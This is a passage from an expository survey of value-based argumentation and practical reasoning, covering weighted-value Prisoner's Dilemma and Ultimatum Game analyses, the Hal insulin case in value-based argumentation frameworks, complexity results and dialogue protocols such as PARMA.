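When w is 0.25 or less, the crossover is zero or negative, and defection is at least as good whatever the other player does. When w is 0.5, the crossover is 0.67, so she should cooperate if p is lower than that and defect if it is higher. When w is 2/3 or more, the crossover is at least 1, and cooperation is at least as good whatever the other player does. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the lower threshold as 0.25 in one place and 0.2 in another. The correct figure is 0.25, because when w is 0.2, cooperating with a player who is certain to defect is worth −0.2, while defecting is worth 0.

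For any weight below 0.25 or above 2/3, the player does not need to know anything about the other player, which is what Atkinson and Bench-Capon wanted. Between those weights, she still needs an estimate of p, so the method replaces assumptions about the other player's beliefs and values with a single probability. This is simpler, but she still needs a basis for the estimate, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest experimental results or knowing that the other player is a relative or teammate. They also note that a reason to expect cooperation from a relative may be a reason to give the relative's money more weight, in which case p and w will change together.

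An agent can then argue for an action because it is better at every p, or over a range that probably contains p. A weaker argument is that the action does no harm, because its expected utility is never negative. This last argument depends on the baseline, which determines what counts as harm. The baseline doesn't affect which action has the higher expected utility, because the same amount is subtracted from all four outcomes. A later section describes a dialogue in which two people argue over what w should be.

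### Why a generous player would cooperate with a defector

The result for weights between 0.25 and 2/3 is the reverse of what most people would expect. For example, a player who gives the other's money half the weight of her own should cooperate if she expects the other to defect, and defect if she expects the other to cooperate. The study of small-scale societies that Atkinson and Bench-Capon use for their second game found that many people will give up money to reward those who cooperate and punish those who don't.

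The two thresholds come from the payoffs. If the other player defects, cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4, so it is worthwhile once 4w exceeds 1. If the other player cooperates, it lowers her payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by only 3, so it is worthwhile only once 3w exceeds 2.

Different payoffs can reverse the pattern. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 4 each and mutual defection pays 2 each, while a lone defector still gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperating with a defector now costs 2 and gives the other player 3 more, while cooperating with a cooperator costs 1 and gives the other player 4 more. A player with w at 0.5 should now cooperate when the other is likely to cooperate, and defect otherwise. The strange result therefore depends on the game's payoffs, so a designer who wanted an agent to return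 favours could not rely on giving it concern for the other player's money.

Guilt comes closer to doing so. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add it as a value that a player demotes by defecting against someone who cooperates. With w at 0.5 and a guilt weight of 1, the value of defecting falls from 3.5p to 2.5p. Cooperating is still worth 1 + 2p, so it is better at every p. A guilt weight of 0.5 is the smallest that makes cooperating at least as good at every p, and the two tie when the other player is certain to cooperate.

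Guilt has no effect when the other player defects, so it cannot make a player with a w below 0.25 cooperate with someone who is certain to defect. If a player cares nothing for the other's money but gives guilt a weight of 3, cooperation is worth 3p − 1 to her and defection is worth p. She should therefore cooperate when she thinks the other player is more likely than not to cooperate (p above 0.5). Atkinson and Bench-Capon also include self-esteem, which falls when a player cooperates and the other defects. If w is 0.5 and there is no guilt, giving self-esteem a weight of 1 makes defection dominant again.

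A game theorist might object that a player with these values isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma at all, because payoffs are supposed to include everything the players care about. Mathematically, the objection is fair, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon have written down a different game. But they also record why the payoffs differ, so an adviser can say "you are giving too little weight to guilt" instead of just proposing a different number. A modeller who may add values freely can justify either action, so it is important to test the method on behaviour that the modeller did not choose.

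### The Ultimatum Game in small societies

Atkinson and Bench-Capon used the Ultimatum Game for such a test. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers some of it to the other, the respondent. If the respondent accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If not, neither gets anything. Two people who cared only about money would settle on the smallest possible offer. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite a meta-analysis of 37 papers which found that proposers offered 40 per cent on average and respondents rejected 16 per cent of offers.

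Atkinson and Bench-Capon divide offers into very high (above half), equal (exactly half), fair (35 to 50 per cent) and low (below 35 per cent). Each offer has two possible responses, which gives eight joint actions. They use six values: the proposer's money, the respondent's money, generosity, equality, and the contentment of each player. An accepted low offer, for example, promotes both players' money and the proposer's contentment, but demotes equality and the respondent's contentment.

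Atkinson and Bench-Capon compared the model's predictions with a 2001 study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, who had people in fifteen small-scale societies play the game. Henrich's team suggested that offers reflect how much people in a society cooperate outside the family and how much they trade. Atkinson and Bench-Capon represented cooperation as a high weight on generosity and trade as a high weight on the respondent's contentment. For other societies, they chose weights to fit descriptions of local customs. In the table, "usual" means the most common offer.

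| Society | Weights chosen for the proposer | Predicted offer | Observed offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamelara, Indonesia | Generosity 1, own money 0.3 | Equal | Usual 50%, mean 58% |
| Orma, Kenya | Respondent's contentment 1, own money 0.3 | Equal | Usual 50% |
| Machiguenga, Peru | Own money 0.3 | Low | Usual below 25% |
| Ache, Paraguay | Own money 1, generosity 1, respondent's money 0.8, equality 0.5 | Equal | Usual 50% |
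| Hadza, Tanzania | Own money 1, respondent's money 0.8, equality 0.5 | Equal if the chance of acceptance is below 0.4, otherwise low | Usual 50% in a large camp, 20% in a small camp |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | Own contentment 1, own money 0.5 | Fair if the chance of acceptance is below 0.4, otherwise low | Usual 40%, mean 38% |

The Lamelara hunt whales in canoes that need a dozen or more people, whereas the Machiguenga rarely work with anyone outside the family. The Ache and the Hadza both share meat. Ache hunters leave their kill at the edge of camp for others to find, while many Hadza hunters share only because they fear the consequences of refusing. The two groups' profiles differ only in the weight on generosity, which is 1 for the Ache and 0 for the Hadza. Among the Gnau, accepting a gift creates an obligation to the giver, so people often refuse large gifts.

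The model appears to fit the results well, particularly for the Hadza, where it predicts a switch in offers between the two camps, but self-interest would explain that switch equally well. In the large camp, respondents rejected 80 per cent of low offers, and proposers usually offered half. In the small camp, respondents rejected 31 per cent, and the usual offer fell to 20 per cent. Suppose that respondents always accept an equal split, which leaves the proposer with 50 per cent of the money. A proposer who offers 20 per cent can expect to keep 16 per cent in the large camp (a fifth of 80) and about 55 per cent in the small one. A proposer who cared only about money would therefore offer half in the large camp and 20 per cent in the small one, as Hadza proposers usually did.

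The model does not capture this explanation because it gives every offer the same chance of acceptance. A single p makes sense in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players choose without seeing each other's move, but in the Ultimatum Game the respondent sees the offer first and is usually more likely to accept a generous one. Because the model ignores this difference, it predicts that a proposer who values only money will always make a low offer, even where low offers are nearly always rejected.

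The Gnau are a harder case for the model. They rejected 40 per cent of offers, so the overall chance of acceptance was 0.6. That is above the crossover of 0.4, so the model should predict a low offer, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon count the observed fair offers as a success. Fair offers would fit the model if the Gnau rejected low offers much more often than other offers, but the overall rate doesn't show whether they did. The neighbouring Au, to whom Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the same profile, rejected 27 per cent of offers and usually offered 30 per cent, which does fit the model.

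Some of the agreement also depends on where the categories begin. In a 2016 conference version, *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon counted an offer as fair only if it was at least 40 per cent. By that standard, the mean Gnau offer of 38 per cent would have been low. The most common Lamelara offer matches the prediction, but the mean Lamelara offer of 58 per cent falls in the very high category.

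The main weakness is that Atkinson and Bench-Capon chose the profiles themselves, already knowing how each society had played. Six adjustable weights are a lot for predicting one of four kinds of offer, and some of the weights are hard to justify except by how the society played. The Hadza, who look for ways to avoid sharing, get a weight of 0.8 on the respondent's money, while the whale hunters get 0. Atkinson and Bench-Capon concede that the profiles reflect their own opinions. They propose a better test, in which researchers would measure people's values with a questionnaire and see whether the answers predict how they play.

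The results so far show that the model can describe the differences between these societies, but not that it can predict them. The strongest evidence that something besides money matters is the observation that Ache and Lamelara proposers usually gave away half, even though responders in both societies accepted every offer.

### Giving reasons for the labels

The labels on the transitions are as open to dispute as the weights. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say an outcome promotes equality when both players receive the same amount. A rejected offer fits that definition because both players get nothing, but their table doesn't count it as promoting equality. They may have a good reason, but a plus or minus sign can't express it.

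*States, goals and values* had already offered a way to state such reasons. In the 2007 model, a goal was only a set of basic facts that had to be true, so there was just one way to achieve it and no room to argue over whether a state achieved it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon added two sets of rules. One defines goals in terms of the basic facts, so that "crash", for instance, means that both trains are in the tunnel. The other specifies which changes promote or demote which values. With these rules, a goal can be any of the four types mentioned earlier:

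| Type of goal | Now | After the action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | False | True | Getting through the tunnel |
| Remedy | True | False | No longer being thirsty |
| Maintenance | True | True | Still living with one's partner |
| Avoidance | False | False | Not having a crash |

Goals defined this way depend on the agent's situation as well as its values. Having $100 promotes wealth only for someone who had less before. A person may want to visit New Orleans without wanting to live there, and an agent with a fixed list of goals would have to delete the visit from its list after the trip. An agent that derives its goals from its values can work out what is worth doing in each new state.

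The rules can also break the deadlock at the tunnel. Suppose the eastbound train counts entering the tunnel as progress only when the westbound train is away. It then has no argument for entering while the westbound train is waiting, and if the westbound train knows this, it can safely go first. But this requires the kind of knowledge about another agent that the 2018 method was meant to do without. With that method, if safety has a weight of 100 and progress a weight of 1, a train should enter only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that the other will stay put. Two trains that reason this way will probably wait forever, and if both became that confident, they would crash. Atkinson and Bench-Capon mention signals and social conventions as other ways to break the deadlock.

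Explicit rules can also express having enough of something. A maximiser always counts more of a good as better, whereas a satisficer stops caring once it reaches a threshold. The meal robot is a satisficer, because a value that has reached its target has no urgency. In a 2014 workshop version of the paper, Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the distinction to overtime. Suppose a man works eight hours a day at £10 an hour, and is satisfied with £80 a day and 15 hours of free time. Even if he ranks money above leisure, he has no reason to accept a ninth hour, so an observer who knew only his ranking would predict his decision wrongly. If his employer cuts the rate to £9, his eight hours bring in £72. A ninth hour would take him to £81 and still leave him 15 hours free, so he now accepts.

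Two people can even agree on the facts and on how their values rank, and still choose differently. In another example from *States, goals and values*, Mary and Jane each have the chance of a job in Australia that would make them rich and famous but separate them from their partners in Britain. Both value money, relationships and happiness, and they may rank the three in the same order, with happiness above money. Jane goes because her rule is that success promotes happiness, while Mary stays because hers is that separation demotes it. In the 2007 model, the two women would just have had different signs on the same transition. With the rules written out, Mary can ask whether Jane will really be happy so far from her partner, and Jane can ask whether Mary will regret turning down the job.

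Each might persuade the other that both success and separation matter, but they would then have to decide which matters more to happiness. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that the common human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains could settle the question. An agent with this tendency would put avoidance and maintenance goals first, and both women would stay in Britain.

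## The insulin dispute: which arguments people with different values can accept

An agent that has collected arguments for and against an action still needs a rule for deciding which to accept, and people with different values may accept different ones. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Bench-Capon sets out such a rule and tries it on a case that legal scholars had already debated. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before collapsing into a coma, he rushes to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The questions are whether he was justified and whether he owes her compensation.

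Jules Coleman argued that Hal was justified but must compensate Carla. George Christie agreed that Hal was justified but denied that he had to pay. Christie reasoned that Hal would have been entitled to save his life even if he had been too poor to pay, so he had no duty to pay even if he could afford it. Bench-Capon breaks the dispute into seven arguments. Three appeal to the value of life, three to the value of property and one to a fact.

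| Argument | Claim | Appeals to | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | A person may use someone else's property to save their own life | Life | Theft |
| Ownership | It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights | Property | Necessity |
| Compensation | If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | Property | Ownership, Danger |
| Poverty | Hal may take the insulin even if he cannot pay, because no one should die of being poor | Life | Compensation |
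| Theft | Poverty is no defence, since the law prosecutes starving people who steal food | Property | Poverty |
| Danger | Hal is endangering Carla's life | Life | Necessity |
| Supply | Carla has plenty of insulin | Fact | Danger |

### Attacks without values

Bench-Capon started from a framework that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung leaves out the content of the arguments and keeps only a graph of which ones attack which. He then asks which sets of arguments a person could reasonably hold together:

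- A set is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks another.
- A conflict-free set is admissible if it defends its members, which means that whenever an outside argument attacks one of them, some member attacks that argument back.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is as large as possible, so that adding any further arguments would make it inadmissible.

A graph without cycles has exactly one preferred extension. It is easy to find by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, rejecting every argument those attack, and repeating with whatever is left. Coleman's position needs only the first three arguments in the table. Nothing attacks Compensation, so it is accepted. Compensation attacks Ownership, so Ownership is rejected. That leaves Necessity with no attacker, so it is accepted too. Hal may therefore take the insulin but must compensate Carla.

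Christie's reply adds Poverty, which attacks Compensation. Poverty is now accepted, Compensation is rejected, Ownership is accepted and Necessity is rejected. Christie wanted only to excuse Hal from paying, but in Dung's framework his argument also removes Hal's justification for taking the insulin.

### Adding values and audiences

Bench-Capon avoids this result by distinguishing an attack from a defeat. In a value-based argumentation framework, or VAF, each argument has a value, and an attack defeats its target for an audience unless that audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. To find which arguments an audience accepts, one deletes the attacks that fail for that audience and applies Dung's definitions to the remaining graph.

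For an audience that puts life first, Ownership attacks Necessity without defeating it. Poverty still defeats Compensation, and the audience still accepts Ownership, but it now accepts Necessity too. It accepts both that infringing property rights is wrong and that Hal was justified, because a set of arguments is conflict-free if no attack within it succeeds. In an example Bench-Capon uses in both 2002 and 2003, one person wants to raise income tax to promote equality and another wants to lower it to promote enterprise. Each can accept that the other has a good argument and still think it matters less than their own.

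Adding the arguments in stages gives these results:

| Arguments in the dispute | Accepted if life comes first | Accepted if property comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity, Ownership, Compensation | Necessity, Compensation | Necessity, Compensation |
| The same, plus Poverty | Necessity, Ownership, Poverty | Necessity, Compensation, Poverty |
| The same, plus Theft and Danger | Danger, Ownership, Poverty, Theft | Necessity, Compensation, Theft |
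| The same, plus Supply | Supply, Necessity, Ownership, Poverty | Supply, Necessity, Compensation, Theft |

The third row is odd because only people who put property above life accept the argument that Hal may save his life. When property comes first, Compensation defeats both Ownership and Danger, so Necessity has no attackers left. When life comes first, Poverty defeats Compensation, which was the only answer to Danger, and Danger defeats Necessity. This makes some moral sense, since someone who excuses Hal from replacing the insulin can no longer say that Carla is safe because he will replace it.

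Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, because people may choose how to rank life and property but not what is true. If Carla has plenty of insulin, Supply therefore defeats Danger for everyone, and both audiences accept Necessity.

An argument is subjectively acceptable if at least one audience accepts it, and objectively acceptable if every audience does. Bench-Capon calls an argument that no audience accepts indefensible. With all seven arguments in the graph, Necessity and Supply are objectively acceptable, Danger is indefensible, and the other four are acceptable to one audience but not the other. (Strictly, an objectively acceptable argument is also subjectively acceptable, but writers often keep "subjectively" for arguments that only some audiences accept.)

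### Why each audience gets one answer

Cycles of attacks can leave a dispute unresolved in Dung's framework. The two arguments about income tax attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions, one containing each argument, and no reason to choose either. Suppose the argument for raising tax promotes equality and the argument for lowering it promotes enterprise. An audience that ranks equality above enterprise deletes the attack on the argument for raising tax, which then defeats the argument for lowering it. An audience with the opposite ranking accepts the argument for lowering tax instead, so each audience has only one preferred extension.

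Bench-Capon proves that this holds generally. If every cycle of attacks contains arguments with at least two different values, each audience has exactly one preferred extension, and it is never empty. In each cycle, some argument with the value the audience ranks lowest there attacks one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle, so the simple procedure for graphs without cycles applies.

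A ranking of values cannot break a cycle between two arguments that have the same value. Suppose someone answers Supply with Shortage, the claim that Carla does not have enough insulin. The two arguments attack each other and both appeal to fact, so an audience that puts life first again has two preferred extensions. One contains Supply and Necessity, and the other contains Shortage and Danger. (Bench-Capon's list for the second omits Theft, but the attacks he describes imply that it belongs there, because Danger defeats its only attacker.) A sceptic who puts life first can therefore resist Necessity by believing Shortage. Bench-Capon concludes that people should settle disputed facts before trying to persuade each other about values.

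The proof also needs an audience that ranks every pair of values in a cycle, with no ties. A shorter version of the case, by Dunne and Bench-Capon (2004), in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, shows why. Three of its four arguments form a cycle:

- Hal may take the insulin because he will otherwise die (life), which attacks the claim that he must replace it.
- Hal must replace the insulin after the emergency (property), which attacks the claim that he must not take it.
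- Hal must not take the insulin because it belongs to Carla (property), which attacks the claim that he may take it.

In Dung's framework, when three arguments attack one another in a cycle, none can be accepted. Once the arguments are assigned values, both the audience that ranks life first and the audience that ranks property first accept that Hal may take the insulin. If life comes first, Carla's ownership is not a strong enough objection. If property comes first, the duty to replace the insulin stands and defeats that objection. But if someone ranks life and property equally, all three attacks succeed and no argument can be accepted. "Every audience" therefore means every strict ranking of the values, which excludes the many people who rank some values equally.

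### Finding common ground

When all seven arguments are considered, the two audiences agree that Hal was justified but still disagree about compensation. Those who put life first accept Poverty and reject Compensation, and those who put property first do the reverse. A mediator could therefore stop them arguing about whether Hal did wrong and tell them that the rest of their dispute depends on how they rank life and property.

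The graph also shows which new arguments could change somebody's mind. Coleman could answer Poverty with Theft, but Theft appeals to property, so it cannot defeat Poverty for people who rank life above property, and they are the ones who most need persuading. Bench-Capon points out that only another argument from life can move them. In his earlier paper, *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), he turns this into advice for disputes with two values. For example, someone can make an objectively acceptable argument indefensible by attacking it, or an argument it relies on, with one that has the same value.

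But someone still has to decide whether Hal pays, and the graph gives two answers. In court, a judge can choose between them by the values behind the law, as Perelman described, but that reason comes from outside the graph. Another option, covered in a later section, is to combine several people's orderings into one.

Even what the audiences agree on depends on which arguments the modeller includes in the graph. Bench-Capon's 2002 version of the case has six arguments, including one that nobody should save their own life by endangering someone else's. Both audiences then reject the claim that Hal was justified by necessity, and Bench-Capon concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it. If Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin, the argument about endangering her no longer applies, and an audience that puts life first accepts both Hal's justification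 and his plea of poverty.

The versions also differ on the direction of one attack. In 2003, the argument that Carla is in danger attacks Hal's justification. In 2004, the attack is reversed, because Dunne and Bench-Capon hold that the actual threat to Hal overrides a potential threat to Carla. Both arguments appeal to life, so the attack succeeds for every audience, whichever direction the modeller chooses. The modeller's choice, rather than any ranking of values, therefore settles whose life matters more, which is perhaps the hardest question in the case.

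"Objectively acceptable" therefore means acceptable under every ranking of these values, given these arguments and these attacks. Bench-Capon explicitly assumes that the disputants already agree on what the arguments are and which attack which. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (2023) reduces the modeller's freedom somewhat by giving each argument a logical claim as well as a value, and by using general principles about when one claim attacks another.

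### Arguments that serve several values

Each argument in a VAF has exactly one value, which can distort a dispute. Suppose Hal's case contains only Necessity, Ownership, Compensation and Danger, and compensating Carla means replacing her insulin before she needs it. Doing so would protect her life as well as her property. But Compensation has only the value of property, so it cannot defeat Danger for an audience that puts life first. That audience would have to conclude that Hal is endangering Carla even though he will replace the insulin in time. If Compensation also had the value of life, it would defeat Danger, and the audience would accept Necessity.

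Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, allow an argument to promote several values, or none. The simple rule for defeat then no longer works, because it compares the attacker's value with the target's and there may be several of each. Using each argument's most important value would be one solution, but Kaci and van der Torre consider it ad hoc. They instead treat a preference between two values as a statement about the arguments that promote them. "Education matters more than enjoyment" could mean any of the following:

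- every argument for education is better than every argument for enjoyment;
- at least one argument for education is better than every argument for enjoyment;
- every argument for education is better than at least one argument for enjoyment.

Kaci and van der Torre attribute to Bench-Capon the strictest reading, in which every argument for one value is better than every argument for the other. This reading is contradictory if an argument promotes both values, because that argument would have to be better than itself. The weaker readings can avoid the contradiction.

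In the main example, a student is deciding whether to watch a football final the night before an exam. One argument for watching is that she wants to discuss the game with her friends, which promotes both enjoyment and social life. She prefers education to enjoyment, and social life to being alone. Under the second reading, the argument for preparing for her exam ranks above both arguments for watching, including the one about her friends, so she should study.

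A few preferences between values rarely determine a complete ranking of arguments, so Kaci and van der Torre use default methods to fill the gaps. An optimistic method ranks every argument as high as the stated preferences allow, and a pessimistic one ranks it as low as they allow. The student's stated preferences don't favour either method, but the choice can change which arguments she accepts. Suppose that arguments B and C attack each other, and that she has said only that she prefers the value of a third argument, A, to the value of B. The optimistic method ranks C equal to A, so C defeats B and she accepts A and C. The pessimistic method ranks C equal to B, which leaves their conflict unresolved, so she accepts only A. Both results use Dung's grounded extension, a cautious standard that leaves out both sides of an unresolved conflict.

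### How the work grows with the number of values

A program can quickly work out which arguments an audience accepts if it knows how that audience ranks the values. According to Dunne and Bench-Capon, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks between them. For a dispute between two people, the program only has to do this twice, once with each person's ranking.

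Finding out whether an argument is acceptable to some audience, or to every audience, is much harder, because k values have k! possible strict rankings. Five values have 120 rankings, and Schwartz's ten have 3,628,800. In *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) say that checking all the rankings of ten values is impractical. A program checking a million rankings a second would need about four seconds for ten values, but 15 days for fifteen and about 77,000 years for twenty.

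Dunne and Bench-Capon show that no method, even one that avoids checking every ranking, is likely to be fast in all cases. Subjective acceptance is NP-complete. It is easy to check that a given audience's ranking leads it to accept the argument, but no known method can find such a ranking efficiently in general. Objective acceptance is co-NP-complete, so it is easy to check a counterexample, which is an audience that rejects the argument.

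Dunne and Bench-Capon prove the result for subjective acceptance by translating a standard logic problem into a dispute. The problem, 3-SAT, is to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list is true. Each variable becomes a cycle of four arguments that alternate between two values, and an audience sets the variable by ranking one value above the other. Each condition becomes an attack on a final argument, and the attack fails if one of the settings satisfies the condition. Some audience therefore accepts the final argument exactly when the logic problem has a solution, so a fast method for finding that audience would also solve 3-SAT.

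The search is difficult partly because ranking an argument's own value highly may not help it. Kim and colleagues describe a dispute over a city development with two arguments each about sustainability, economics and traffic. One of the sustainability arguments is acceptable to only one of the six possible audiences, which ranks traffic first, economics second and sustainability last. The other sustainability argument attacks it and defeats it under every ranking. Only an economic argument can remove that attacker, and that economic argument needs a traffic argument to defend it.

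Paul Dunne had conjectured that the problem would be easy if no more than two arguments shared a value, but Kim and colleagues prove that it is still hard. When three arguments can share a value, it is hard even if the attacks form a tree, a shape that makes the main questions in Dung's framework easy.

Kim and colleagues also found some easier cases. In one, no value is shared by more than two arguments, and the arguments fall into two camps with no attacks inside either camp. Another case depends on a graph that links two arguments if one attacks the other or if they share a value. If this graph is close enough to a tree, the time needed grows only in proportion to the graph's size.

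A mediator might also want to know whether accepting an argument depends on how people rank two particular values. Dunne and Bench-Capon call an ordered pair of values critical for an argument if some audience with that order accepts the argument and no audience with the reverse order does. In the Hal case without Supply, ranking property above life is critical for Necessity. Identifying critical pairs is probably even harder than deciding subjective or objective acceptance.

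Bench-Capon's main reply to such results is that most disputes involve few values, often only two. The results are a more serious problem for anyone who uses all ten of Schwartz's values and adds more specific ones, such as health or privacy.

### Working back from people's views to their values

So far, the audiences' views have followed from the graph and the values. In *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2017) start from the views instead, taking up a question they first raised in a 2016 paper. Suppose several people each report which arguments defeat which, and their reports differ. The set of reports is rationalisable if one shared graph of attacks, with one value for each argument, can explain them all by differences in how the people rank the values.

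Take the four arguments in Christie's version of the Hal case, and suppose that Maya, Tom and Ruth report the following:

| Attack | Maya | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty on Compensation | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Compensation on Ownership | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Ownership on Necessity | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Bench-Capon's two values explain Maya's and Tom's positions, since she puts life first and he puts property first. They cannot explain Ruth's view that Ownership survives the attack from Compensation. That is possible only if the two arguments have different values and she ranks Ownership's value higher.

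Relabelling the four arguments with two values doesn't help. An attack can fail only if the two arguments have different values, so the reported failures would require Necessity to share a value with Compensation, and Ownership with Poverty. Maya says that Ownership's attack on Necessity fails, so she must rank Necessity's value above Ownership's. That ranking would also put Compensation's value above Poverty's, so Poverty could not defeat Compensation, but Maya says it does.

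A third value solves the problem. Suppose that Compensation appeals to reparation, the value of making good the harm one has done, and the other arguments keep their original values. These rankings then give exactly the reports in the table:

- Maya ranks life first, then reparation, then property.
- Tom ranks reparation first, then property, then life.
- Ruth ranks property first, then life, then reparation.

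Some reports cannot be explained this way, however many values one adds. In an example from Airiau and colleagues, one person reports that A defeats B, B defeats C and C defeats A, while another person, who knows the same arguments, reports that none of these attacks succeeds. The second person would have to rank B's value above A's, C's above B's and A's above C's, which is impossible, so the disagreement must come from something other than a ranking of values.

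The difficulty of this problem depends mainly on whether the number of values is limited. Airiau and colleagues show that, without a limit, a program can solve it quickly by taking the union of everyone's reported defeats as the shared graph and then checking each person separately. With a limit of three or more values, the problem is NP-complete in general, at least when people may know different arguments. It is easy if everyone knows the same arguments and there are at most two values.

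Limiting the number of values makes the problem harder to solve but a solution more informative. If every argument may have its own value, many disagreements will look like disagreements about values, whatever caused them. Airiau and colleagues note that people may also interpret the same argument differently, especially when they don't know all the facts. Ruth may care less about reparation than about property, or she may doubt that Hal will pay. A mediator would have to ask her which it is, because the three reports fit both explanations.

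## Dialogues over what to do: who decides which values count

To find out whether Ruth cares little about reparation or just doubts that Hal will pay, a mediator has to talk to her. Researchers who want programs to take part in such conversations write rules that set who may speak, what they may say at each point, and when the conversation ends. The rules also determine whose ranking of values decides the outcome, which matters most when the parties already agree on the facts.

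### What the parties start with and what they want

Much of this research uses a classification that Douglas Walton and the logician Erik Krabbe published in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They sort conversations by what the parties start with and what they are trying to achieve. Three of their six types matter most for choosing actions:

| Type | What the parties start with | What the dialogue is for | What each party wants |
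|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolving the conflict by talking | To persuade the other |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Making a deal | The best deal for themselves |
| Deliberation | A need for action | Reaching a decision | To influence the decision |

The remaining types are inquiry, where nobody knows the answer to a question, information-seeking, where one party does, and the quarrel.

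In *Computational Representation of Persuasive Argument*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney try to make the types of dialogue more precise by comparing what each party wants at the start. Suppose two friends are planning a holiday. If one wants to ski and the other wants not to, persuasion might resolve their disagreement. If only one of them has a view, the other can ask for a plan, and if neither has a view, they deliberate. They can negotiate when there are two things to decide. A friend who wants to ski and to hire a car can trade with one who wants neither, each giving way on one point.

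By this test, two friends with opposite wishes are not deliberating, even if they have to settle on one holiday, though other writers say that they are. Cogan, Parsons and McBurney, in *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?*, also found inconsistencies when they re-examined the types by their preconditions. For questions about values, it is more useful to ask who decides. In persuasion, one party decides and the other tries to influence that decision, whereas in deliberation the parties have to decide together.

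### Rules for arguing over a proposal

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *A Dialogue Game Protocol for Multi-Agent Argument over Proposals for Action*, turn their scheme for practical arguments into PARMA, a persuasion game for two players. A journal version appeared in 2005. A player states a position by giving the scheme's five parts in a fixed order, since each statement requires the player to have made the ones before it: circumstances, action, consequences, goal and value.

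Every statement goes into the speaker's commitment store, a public list of claims that the speaker must defend if the other player attacks them. The speaker need not believe these claims. The other player can ask about a missing part of the position, and the speaker must then supply it or admit to not knowing. The other player can also deny any part the speaker has committed to.

A speaker who accepts a denial becomes committed to the opposite of the original claim, and the discussion continues. If the speaker rejects the denial, the program records a disagreement and the dialogue ends. The dialogue can also end when the players agree on an action or when either player leaves, which they may do at any time.

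Atkinson and colleagues count fifteen kinds of attack, with 34 variants between them. For example, a player may simply deny the stated circumstances or may also say what the circumstances really are. They illustrate the game with two people who are going on holiday together, one of whom wants a beach and the other to ski. Suppose the first proposes that, since they both have a week off in January, they should fly to a beach resort, where they will rest, which is good for their health. The skier could object in any of these ways, among others:

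| Objection | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The circumstances are different | "You have no leave left" | Investigation |
| The action would have other consequences | "The resort is closed in January" | Knowledge of causes |
| The consequences would not achieve the goal | "A week with your cousins is no rest" | Logic |
| The goal would not promote the value | "Lying around isn't healthy" | Social theory |
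| Another action would achieve the same goal | "We could rest at a mountain hotel" | Preferences between actions |
| The action would demote another value | "It would be dull" | Preferences between values |
| The value is not worth promoting | "Nobody goes on holiday for their health" | Preferences between values |

Evidence can settle the first two objections. If the friends disagree about whether the resort is open, they should both accept that one of them is wrong, and they can ring the resort to find out. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that the friends may never resolve a disagreement over values.

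Some objections combine the two. "It would be dull" is partly a prediction and partly a claim that dullness matters more than rest. The skier's friend could dispute the prediction by listing things to do at the resort, or accept it and reply that a dull week is just what she needs. The fourth objection is even harder to classify. *Computational Representation of Persuasive Argument* treats it as a dispute about what is true, which is reasonable for rest and health. But Mary and Jane disagreed over whether success or separation mattered more to happiness, which they could not have settled by looking anything up.

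PARMA is better at locating disagreements about values than at resolving them. It has no move for saying that one value matters more than another. A player who thinks that health is a poor reason for choosing a holiday has to deny that health is a value at all, which is a much stronger claim. If the other player rejects the denial, the game ends. Atkinson and colleagues say that the players would then need to agree on an ordering of values, perhaps through another type of dialogue, but they don't develop the idea further.

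A software agent also needs to know which objections it can raise. In *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney make this depend on the agent's own beliefs and values. Each belief has a certainty from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true), so an unsure agent can object that a claim may not be true, while a confident one can deny it. An agent can object to a side effect only if it demotes one of the agent's own values, so the listener may not care about the objection.

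Atkinson and colleagues wrote a Java program that lets two people play PARMA. It checks whether each move is legal, displays both players' commitments and records everything they attempt. Casual users had too many options and needed to know the underlying theory to choose the right one. Uncooperative players could also frustrate a discussion without breaking a rule. Atkinson and colleagues responded with PARMENIDES, a website that takes users through the justification for a policy and lets them disagree at selected points.

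Atkinson and Wyner (2013), in *The Value of Values*, describe two successors. In the Structured Consultation Tool, a government presents its policy as a series of questions, so it can see whether a citizen objects to the facts, the predicted consequences or the values. In the Critique Tool, citizens build their own proposals from menus, and the program criticises them on the basis of the government's proposal. This helps citizens see where they and the government differ, but it treats the government's position as the standard.

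### White and Black discuss the Prisoner's Dilemma

In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2018 paper, the speakers discuss how important each value is. One speaker supports an action by listing values and their weights. The other may ask whether a listed value is relevant, whether one is missing, or whether a weight is too high or too low.

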